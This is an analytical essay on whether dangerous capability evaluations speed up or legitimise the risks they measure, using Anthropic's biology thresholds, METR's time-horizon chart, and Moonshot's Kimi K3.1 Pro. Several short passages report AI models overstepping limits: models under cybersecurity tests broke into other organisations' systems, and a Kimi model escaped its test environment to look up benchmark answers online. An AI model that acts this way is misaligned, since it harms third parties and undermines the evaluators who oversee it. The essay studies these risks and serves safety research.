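# Whether dangerous capability evaluations can backfire by advertising or legitimizing capabilities

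## What dangerous capability evaluations are and how their results spread

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, whether or not the model is inclined to do it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run these tests before they release a model and sometimes during training. External evaluators, such as the research organisation METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, run them too.

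Models pick up abilities in training that their developers neither intended nor foresaw. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues made an early case for testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They argued that developers and regulators cannot limit the dangers unless they can find those abilities, and that test results should inform decisions about training, release and security. They also warned that running the tests and publishing the results could itself do harm. The same result may alarm a legislator, excite an investor, and convince a rival that it is falling behind. Whether these side effects outweigh the value of the warning depends a good deal on what the test measures and who sees the results.

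### One test from start to finish

On September 1, 2026, the American company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted customers. Developers use a system card to report a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this pair discusses chemical and biological weapons in some detail.

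A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

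Evaluators can't safely test the making of a weapon, so they use proxies. For CB-1, Anthropic gave the model virology questions with images and two long tasks in which it designs the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. In another task, the model designs DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and evade screening by DNA synthesis companies. Specialists in biological and chemical defence also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated how much it added.

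A model that refuses such requests would fail even if it had the capability being tested. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means prompting, tools or extra training intended to bring out the most a model can do. Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, for most of this work. The human participants generally had web search and research tools as well. Even this version of the model sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

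The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the pathogen tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On the virology questions it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. It did much worse on the DNA task, meeting all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test measures anything biologically real and plans to drop it. The biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. One of three chemistry experts gave it zero.

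Anthropic concluded from this evidence that the model should count as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It then released Fable 5.1 with filters that block dangerous biology requests in real time, along with controls on who gets exemptions and security against theft of the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the previous model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they stopped too much harmless work, but had continued to block virology and toxicology.

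People at Anthropic made the decision by weighing a lot of mixed evidence; the score did not trigger it. They admitted that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. In an outside review, MCNAIR noted that the CB-2 decision depended on labour-intensive exercises. After reading the card for the next model in the series, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the CB-2 verdict but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The outcome also largely carried over from earlier models, which Anthropic had already treated as having CB-1 capabilities. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same verdict, with the same safeguards, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

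### What a score can and cannot establish

A general capability benchmark is a standard set of tasks that measures useful ability without focusing on a particular harm. A dangerous capability evaluation may use similar tasks, but the evaluators have to connect them to a way someone could get hurt. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, emphasizes what the model adds to what a given person or group already has, since help with a laboratory protocol is of little use to someone without a laboratory. The guide describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage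 work. Anyone who reads only the first result will think the danger is closer than the two results together suggest.

Shevlane and colleagues also distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. They call tests of its tendencies alignment evaluations, which check for things like resistance to being shut down. A model that refuses every request about pathogens may still be able to answer, and someone who removes the refusals gets the information. So Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it misbehaves.

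Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model's success on a test proves it has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. On one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of a common type. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. A high score therefore advertises a real capability, but a low score is a weaker justification for releasing a model than it appears.

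### The border with general benchmarks

To judge whether a model could act on its own or automate AI research, evaluators test whether it can write software and run experiments without supervision. They worry that such a model could speed up the development of more powerful models faster than anyone can oversee. The tasks in these tests closely resemble work that many customers pay for, whereas tests of whether a model can help someone acquire a pathogen measure an ability few customers want.

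Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how little can separate dangerous capability evaluations from measures of general ability. The company held that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold because the model was not close to replacing its researchers and because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The evidence in that part of the model's card includes an index called AECI, which began as an internal offshoot of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure of general ability, according to the corrections to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. METR later relied on progress on the same index when it examined the company's pace and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. People can also read the same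 evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is also used in two ways. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. METR publishes such work as evidence about risk. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its tests of public models as evidence about the acceleration of AI research. Others call the time horizon a benchmark and use it to predict when AI will replace office workers.

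Much of the dispute over whether evaluations backfire concerns this overlap. If a test of dangerous ability is nearly a test of commercial ability, publishing the score gives developers a goal to pursue and investors a reason to fund them. But developers would have measured and advertised their models' coding skill anyway, so the safety test may add very little. Cybersecurity lies somewhere in between. Finding flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and Anthropic sells defenders a product built on Mythos 5.1 that does it.

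### Who receives the result

The developer's staff see the scores first, including the managers who decide on release and often the researchers who will train the next model. External evaluators may see the model before the public does, on terms the developer sets. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some now get days with a model instead of weeks. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies grant access voluntarily.

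The system card usually comes out on the day of release, and everyone reads the same document. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the chapters on weapons and cyberattack appear alongside dozens of pages on coding, finance and science, and Anthropic says in the summary that the model has the strongest cyber capabilities of any it has released. A security officer and a prospective buyer will read that sentence differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement for the next version, presents the biology and cyber safeguards as the reason the company can offer the model to all users, a few lines above the price.

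Governments receive results partly because the law now requires it. Anthropic documents its risk assessments under a framework meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. In a progress report, METR (2025) described its work as contributing directly to companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. METR also addresses the public, and its website gives its purpose as informing people about both the risks and the capabilities of advanced AI. The capability findings, at least, have reached many people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly reposting METR's chart of time horizons, often to argue that AI will soon replace much of the workforce.

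Developers know that their rivals read this material too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check most of the evidence behind them.

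### The hazards that early proponents foresaw

To spread evaluation results, Shevlane and colleagues recommended reporting incidents to other developers and regulators, sharing risk assessments before release, and giving demonstrations to politicians and the public. They also recognized that this might spread more than they intended.

Their main fear was that the field would spread dangerous capabilities or hasten their development. A published result might prompt a state to invest in new weapons or cyberattacks; the paper cites the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. A dataset written to test for a dangerous skill can also be used to train it, and elicitation techniques would help a criminal draw the same abilities out of a similar model. Researchers also create dangerous models when they deliberately train them for study. The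 paper compares the more inventive work of this kind to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities to learn how it might behave.

Sharing results before release may also increase competitive pressure, because competitors may learn of a coming product and rush out their own. Dangerous and general capabilities tend to rise together, so a developer may also learn from a rival's scores that it is behind and decide to spend less time on safety. The paper suggests that developers promptly tell each other about alignment problems, but report only that a model has passed some high threshold for dangerous capabilities and withhold the other results on those capabilities until release.

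The paper also lists superficial improvements as a hazard. If developers train a model to pass the safety tests, the tests stop indicating risk, much as Volkswagen's emissions results stopped indicating pollution. This can happen by accident when test questions leak into training data. The paper treats overtrust, where people put too much faith in a reassuring result and release a risky model, as a limitation of testing rather than a hazard, but this matters little here because the harm would still come partly from the test. The remaining hazard is harm during the test itself, which is a different kind of backfire. Examples came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models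 under test had entered the systems of three other organisations.

The paper's list has two gaps that are easier to see now. It warned that developers would train models to look harmless, but said less about developers training them to score high. It also considered investment in weapons programmes and tools of repression, but not in AI companies. Both gaps probably arose because the paper focused mostly on offensive capabilities. Its table of dangerous capabilities does include building AI systems and planning over long periods, which are the entries any ordinary developer would be glad to improve.

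### Information hazards and the counterfactual question

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type, the attention hazard, fits evaluations especially well. It arises from drawing attention to facts that may already be available to anyone who looks. A person who wants to do harm has many possible methods and little idea which will work. If a respected laboratory devotes a chapter to one of them, with scores, it helps him choose. The chapter could also help an engineer decide which ability to improve next.

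Neither concept is enough to determine whether a particular test did any damage. That also requires the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with an evaluation and what would have happened without it. Because a developer can run a test and keep the result private, the effect of running the test should be separated from the effect of publishing the result. The harm that matters most in the debate is acceleration, meaning that dangerous AI arrives earlier than it otherwise would have. A published score causes acceleration only if someone acts on it who would not otherwise have learned much the same thing about as soon.

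Rivals can usually learn about a model's coding ability quickly without a published evaluation, because once the model is on sale they can buy access and test it within an hour. Most users can't check the virology score of Mythos 5.1 this way, because filters on the public version keep them from testing what the model knows. Publishing results therefore adds the most information when the developer has blocked a capability or has not released the model.

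An evaluation's benefits, too, should be credited to it only if they would not have happened without it. Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's biological safeguards, so its own scores do little to explain them, though Anthropic might have had no reason to build them without tests on the earlier models. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a test, but researchers can examine who knew what before a result came out, what they did afterwards, and whether they had other reasons to do it.

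## Evaluations as targets for training

An evaluation can increase the ability it measures in three ways. Its tasks can end up in a model's training data. Developers can build practice tasks that resemble it. Or a company can see the published score and decide the ability is worth pursuing, even if nobody there looks at the tasks. These cases do different damage and take different evidence to detect, though people call all of them training to the test.

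Leaking an evaluation's tasks mainly makes its scores less reliable. A model that has memorised the answers scores higher without becoming much better at the work, unless the answers contain something dangerous. Evaluators can check for this by writing new tasks of the same difficulty and seeing whether the score drops. Models can also find answers during the test. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that an earlier model from the Chinese developer Moonshot escaped its test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online.

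Practice tasks are different because they make the model more capable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Any task that a program can grade can be used this way, so an automatically scored evaluation is also a design for a training task. Someone inside a company could check whether an evaluation had been used this way by looking for training tasks that closely copy it. An outsider could only look for much larger gains on the test's kind of task than on related tasks. Such gains wouldn't prove that the developer copied the test, because it may have trained on that kind of task for its customers anyway.

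The hardest effect to show is that a company adopted a new goal because of an evaluation score. Internal targets stated in the evaluation's units would be good evidence, especially if the company had shown little interest in the capability before. But a company that already wanted the capability would look much the same from outside.

METR's time horizon is a good case for trying to tell these apart because it is famous, it measures something developers want, and METR has published enough about it for outsiders to work out how someone might train toward it.

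### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably holds a password, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a program for testing stock trades run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

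The researchers first timed people with relevant skills over more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, explained in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. METR estimates the length of tasks for which it has no successful attempt.

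Then the models try the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a data page from a research institute that tracks AI progress. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the chance of success is

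p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen.

In this invented example, a model attempts the same number of tasks at each of five lengths. The last column shows its results if its developer then trains it further on four-hour tasks and it improves only on those.

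| Time a skilled human needs | Success at first | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 77% | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 23% | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes | 8% | 8% |

A logistic curve with β = 0.6 passes through all the figures in the middle column. It crosses 50% at 64 minutes and 80% at about 13 minutes, a fivefold gap that is roughly what Kwa and colleagues found for real models. No logistic curve passes through all the figures in the last column, but the best-fitting one crosses 50% at about 100 minutes. The 50% horizon has grown by more than half, although the model has improved at only one of the five task lengths.

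When the paper came out in March 2025, one of the best models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, they would reach a month of human working time between late 2028 and early 2031.

Progress has been much faster than that. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026, METR had put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. At the original pace, models would have gone from 50 minutes to less than three hours by then. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but the change made little difference to the long-run trend. When METR (2026) revised the set in January, the doubling time since 2019 went from 195.8 days to 196.5. In November, Kinniment and colleagues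 reported that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

METR and its critics agree that the horizon of any particular model is very uncertain. Nine months after the paper, one of its main authors listed the measure's limits in a note for METR. The published horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true value was nearer three and a half hours or six and a half. For Opus 4.6 the interval was wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said this was because there were few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them were guesses.

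The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

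However, equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

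The name also misleads people. A model with a five-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people five hours, so people can't safely hand it every such task. The five hours is how long people take, and it doesn't show how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. When METR applied the same method elsewhere, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models see poorly.

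### Could a developer train toward it?

METR withholds the content of most of its tasks so that they don't end up in training data, by accident or on purpose. This closes off most of the first route but does less about the second, because METR published a short description of each task in its largest set.

One critic of the chart explained how a developer could use those descriptions to get a longer horizon for its model. In 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four, and only 14 of the original tasks fell in that range. Most tasks of roughly that length were either cybersecurity contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, or machine-learning engineering. A developer could generate practice problems of those two kinds or buy them from a data company. With so few tasks in the range, solving one or two more would noticeably raise the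 model's measured horizon.

The critic also thought the reverse might have happened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours long, which pulled the curve down. The critic believed there were only six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and suspected that Anthropic had avoided training on them because they were dangerous. If so, Anthropic's caution about hacking made its model look less capable of long tasks in general. This is a guess about Anthropic's training, but it illustrates how much a few tasks in one field could change the estimate.

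Developers have good commercial reasons to train on programming and security problems, so none of this proves that anyone gamed the chart, and the critic didn't claim that anyone had. The critic did argue that the steady exponential trend came almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve. A METR researcher replied that many other curves give the same trend, which seems right, since the trend comes from newer models solving longer tasks. The count of 14 describes the original set of tasks. METR added longer ones in January 2026 and again in November, though it admitted in the January update that the latest models failed relatively few of them.

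A number this noisy is also a poor target. Developers improve models by hill-climbing, which means making a change, measuring the result, keeping the change if the score goes up, and repeating. This requires a score precise enough to show small improvements. According to the note for METR, it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A company's own tests can be far more useful. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, for instance, reports 61.2% on an internal test of long programming tasks, up from 55.95% for the previous model, and credits large-scale reinforcement learning with strengthening that ability. Moonshot didn't need METR's tasks to train its model on long tasks or to measure whether the training had helped.

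Developers train heavily on tasks that a program can grade, and models then do better on such tasks than on messier real work. According to the note for METR, an evaluator who wants a gradable test that doesn't exaggerate real ability must essentially build more realistic exercises than the developers have. Developers would very much like to train on such exercises. The risk is therefore greatest for a new evaluation that can automatically grade work nobody could grade before, and rather small for one more set of programming problems.

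*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's latest tasks included designing new evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find this kind of judgement hard to train because success is difficult to define or slow to confirm. METR's researchers scored the evaluation designs themselves, which a developer can't easily do for the enormous number of attempts that reinforcement learning needs. An automatic grader that agreed with METR's staff would be much more valuable to publish, but also more dangerous, because developers could train models against it.

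### Do developers aim at it?

The argument over METR's chart is mostly about the third route. The chart measures long stretches of independent work on tasks close to AI research, and some people who find it useful also think this is about the last thing a safety organisation should encourage companies to compete on. They argue that a public chart gives companies a common scale for comparing themselves, even if every company runs similar tests privately.

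One METR researcher, writing personally in an online discussion, conceded part of this, saying that it is hard to draw attention to such a measure during a boom without adding some excitement about the measure. But the researcher argued that companies already believed AI might soon improve itself and were openly working toward it, while the public did not know this, so the public mainly learned from the chart what the companies already thought.

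The researcher then described what the world would look like if the chart's main effect were more investment in self-improving AI. Companies would be asking METR how to make their models work more independently. Business customers would choose between models by time horizon. Leaked or public roadmaps would set targets, such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. The researcher compared this with computer chips, where manufacturers could plan the next generation along a known trend, which probably sped the industry up. The researcher thought such planning was much harder with time horizons.

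Naming these signs in advance was useful, but they would miss a lot. METR would know if companies were asking it for advice, but a company with hundreds of engineers training agents has little reason to ask. Companies also rarely publish their roadmaps. And the signs are suited to detecting a large effect. If a research manager saw the chart, decided that the company was behind on long tasks and moved ten people onto the problem, none of the signs would appear.

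An employee of a frontier developer joined the same discussion and said that outsiders exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmarks. The employee argued that the products have hundreds of millions of users, and that an ordinary customer choosing between two of them doesn't know or care about benchmark results. The employee also said that the company did want models that could handle long tasks and AI research, and had been open about it, but that METR's benchmark was not the reason. An employee has an obvious interest in saying so and can speak for only one company, and the argument about ordinary customers leaves out businesses, engineers and investors. But the claim fits the commercial facts, since a model that can finish a day's programming saves a customer a day's wages whether or not a benchmark measures it.

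The timing supports the employee too. Horizons had been growing exponentially for about six years before METR published them, so developers can't have been aiming at the chart for most of that time. Kwa and colleagues already suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. Most of the later acceleration probably came from developers' explicit focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, rather than from the chart. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in those two fields. Early in 2026, a forum post also titled *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update still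 found exponential growth in some abilities, but that alone doesn't show whether the pace had slowed.

METR's original time horizon covered mostly software and research tasks. If companies had been training for those tasks specifically, horizons in software should have become longer than those in mathematics, but METR found the two fairly similar. This is evidence against companies having trained narrowly on METR's tasks, but it doesn't rule out that the chart made long, independent work in general look more important.

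METR also seems to have followed the developers' interests at least as much as it led them. Rein told AXRP's host that the tasks were so heavily about software because the catastrophes METR worries about depend on programming, cybersecurity and AI research, but also because developers were already concentrating on these fields and answers there are easier to check. If a safety organisation picks an ability because companies are already improving it, the organisation will rarely be the reason they improve it.

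By late 2026 developers had at least adopted METR's unit, the task horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google now report for work inside their own companies with estimates of METR's horizon extrapolated from general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew from June to October, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam uses this to argue that forecasters are too excited. The gap also suggests that the companies are not aiming at the chart, since a company that wanted to win on METR's scale would be unlikely to publish a much smaller number. Still, OpenAI now has a series in the same kind of unit, which its managers can try to push up. Reporting a number is not the same as setting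 a target for it, but this is closer to the roadmap in the METR researcher's list than anything in the original paper.

People inside the companies know the chart. Transformer quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described it in 2025 as many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. It has very likely affected what someone at a developer chose to work on. But the companies already had commercial reasons to train models on long tasks and already hoped to automate their own research, so the chart has probably brought forward the ability to do long tasks only slightly.

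### Abilities that sell and abilities that don't

Many defenders of dangerous capability evaluations say the worry that companies will train models to score well on them applies to cybersecurity and AI research but hardly at all to bioweapons, where few companies want a better score. Companies can also use a bioweapons test to make their products safer, by checking whether a filter works or whether removing certain data from training has removed the ability.

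This is broadly right, but the division between biology and computing isn't so neat. A drug company would gladly pay for a model that can explain why a virology experiment failed. If evaluators test for that ability because a weapon-maker would need it too, a developer might have respectable reasons to want a better score. The claim is safest for tasks that only an attacker would attempt. It also assumes that all developers care about their reputations, but a state that wants better cyberweapons would have good reason to train a model to do well on a hacking test.

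Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a rare case of a developer deliberately giving up part of such a score. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download it and run it without Moonshot's supervision. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. It said it did not want an open model to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

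Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, and by Moonshot's count a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%. A company trying to maximize its score on this test would have released the version trained without the cuts, which scored higher than DeepSeek's model.

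The developer trained the model both ways, so this comparison doesn't rely on guessing what the developer would otherwise have done, as most such arguments do. The 9.5-point difference looks modest, but scores near 100% have little room to rise, and the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

The sacrifice did little harm to Moonshot in the market, however. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot put that result near the top of its announcement. It also had reasons besides caution, since K3's escape from its test environment had drawn scrutiny in August, and the week before the release China had proposed restricting exports of AI tools for writing malware and finding software flaws. The case shows that a developer will give up points on a test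 of dangerous capabilities when the skills it sells are hardly affected, but not what would happen if customers noticed the loss.

It also shows that a developer can make its model far better at hacking without looking at a hacking test or training on hacking material. About five-sixths of the improvement over K3, measured in points, remained after the hacking material was removed. On the log-odds scale underlying METR's logistic curve, which adjusts for scores bunching near the top, the share is almost three-quarters. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so K3 may have learned some hacking before the material was removed, but it could exploit only a third of the flaws. Most of the remaining ability apparently came from getting better at programming and at long, many-step work.

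## Effects on investment and the expected pace of progress

Kimi K3.1 Pro got most of its hacking ability from general progress in programming, which requires money for computing power and skilled staff. An evaluation could therefore bring dangerous abilities closer by convincing investors to put more money into AI, even if no developer ever trained toward the evaluation.

For an evaluation to speed up dangerous capabilities through investment, investors must see the result, trust it, and raise their expectations enough to put in money they would otherwise have held back. Developers must then spend that money on more computing power and staff, and dangerous abilities must arrive sooner as a result. Investors cite evaluations in public, and more computing power very probably speeds up progress, but it is much harder to show that an evaluation ever led to investment that would not have happened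 anyway. METR's time horizon chart is the best place to look for such evidence, because so many investors and journalists have used it.

### How a measurement could release money

Investors have good reason to discount what AI companies say about themselves. When Anthropic announced that Claude was speeding up AI development, the economist Brad DeLong accepted in *Programmer "Productivity"* that its programmers were writing much more code, but he saw the announcement as an attempt to sell its shares at a higher price. METR has no shares to sell. It gets most of its funding from philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but no cash, from the big AI companies, according to a New York Times article by Kevin Roose, republished in Malaysia's The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

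Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion that will be worth $16 billion if AI agents keep improving and $6 billion if they stall (these figures are invented). A company that gives continued improvement a 30% chance expects a value of 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 6 = $9 billion, so it doesn't build. If a measurement it trusts raises that chance to 50%, the expected value becomes $11 billion and it builds. A company that already put the chance at 60% would have built anyway, but it would stop the project if a disappointing measurement cut its estimate to 35%, because the expected value would fall to $9.5 billion.

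METR has published disappointing results too. In a 2025 trial, it found that AI tools made software developers 19% slower, though the developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. Rogé Karma used that study in The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (2025) to question whether the promised productivity gains would ever come. By early 2026, however, METR thought the tools probably made developers about 20% faster. Its *Progress Report* (2026) called the trial's method unreliable because some developers now refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

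### How investors and journalists used the chart

In 2026, one contributor to METR's task suite was less proud of the work than before. The contributor had looked at the most influential articles that used the time horizon chart and thought they emphasized safety no more than other writing about frontier AI. One of them was *2026*, an essay published that January by Sequoia Capital, one of the world's best-known venture capital firms. Since venture capitalists tend to follow one another, the contributor thought the chart had probably brought more funding into AI.

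In their essay, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". They credited METR with tracking it and extrapolated from a doubling time of about seven months. They projected that agents would reliably complete a day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037.

The dates follow roughly from a doubling time of seven months. Grady and Huang thought agents could already work reliably for about 30 minutes. An eight-hour day is 16 times as long, which takes four doublings, or 28 months. A working year of 2,000 hours takes about twelve doublings, or seven years. Both assumptions were cautious compared with METR's figures. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, although at a 50% success rate, which few people would call reliable. Horizons were also doubling faster by then. With a doubling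 every four months, agents would reach a working year in 2030.

Grady and Huang admitted that agents still fail and lose track of what they are doing, but they passed on none of the warnings in METR's (2026) note on the measure's limits from the same month. METR called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". It warned that different reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could produce quite different trends, and that its tasks are self-contained, while people usually need to collaborate on work that lasts for months.

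The chart takes up one paragraph of a long essay. The partners base most of their case on products, above all Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which they thought had crossed an important threshold in the previous few weeks. They thanked several people for reading drafts, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. A firm that can ask such people how their models are improving probably didn't need METR's chart to find out. The partners also addressed the essay to start-up founders and urged them to build on top of agents. Any investment it prompted would mostly have gone to companies that use frontier models, and would have reached the frontier developers later as payments from those companies.

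Foundation Capital, a second venture firm, made a similar case in *Software, meet your new user*. The article printed METR's chart near an estimate that Claude Code was producing 4% of all public code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. Here too, the chart supported an argument that already had evidence from actual use.

Roose made the largest claims for the chart. He wrote that Wall Street investors were studying it for signs that the boom was speeding up or fading, and thought it might be only a slight exaggeration to say that it was holding up the world's stock market. He also wrote that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping the line rising. But his article in The Star quotes no investor who changed a decision because of the chart, and companies had many other reasons to spend the money.

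The contributor's last example was Karma's 2026 article *So, About That AI Bubble*, which reconsidered whether AI was a bubble. According to the contributor, the article used the time horizon as evidence that it wasn't. But Karma also cited demand for computing that exceeded supply, agents that businesses were paying for, and MIT research that put models' success rate on complex white-collar tasks at 65%. Without METR's chart, journalists and investors could have used the MIT figure to make much the same point. Similarly, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a programme about why people changed their forecasts, discusses the rapid growth in AI revenue before the METR graph.

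The contributor complained more broadly that the chart helps AI companies, their investors and their suppliers more than it helps the public. Many people use AI every day and already have a fair idea of what it can do, even if it is about six months out of date. The contributor accepted that governments also seem to learn from the chart and may be better aligned with the public than companies are.

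An investor can do more with the chart than an ordinary person can, but an investor who talks to developers and sees their sales figures also learns less from it. The capabilities it measures have recently been doubling in less than six months, so someone who judges AI by a chatbot from six months ago may have badly underestimated it. The complaint is strongest for investors in between, such as pension funds or wealthy individuals, who have money to invest but no contacts at companies like OpenAI.

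### The comparison with Moore's law

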